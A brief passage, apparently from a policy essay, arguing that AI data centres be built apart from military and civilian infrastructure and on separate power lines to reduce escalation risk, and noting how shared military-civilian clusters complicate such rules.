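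Buffer zones help prevent fights on the border by keeping patrols from meeting. The equivalent for data centres is to keep them away from anything else a rival might want to hit or fear losing. Delaney suggests building them apart from critical military and civilian infrastructure. A strike on an AI cluster beside a missile command could cause the same kind of alarm as the Indian strike on Nur Khan in 2025. Separate power lines would also help, so that an attack on a cluster did not cut off a city's electricity.

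Military and civilian computing are hard to keep separate if the armed forces come to depend on the same clusters as everyone else. A government could then describe almost any large data centre as a military target, so the rule would need to specify whether shared data centres count as one.
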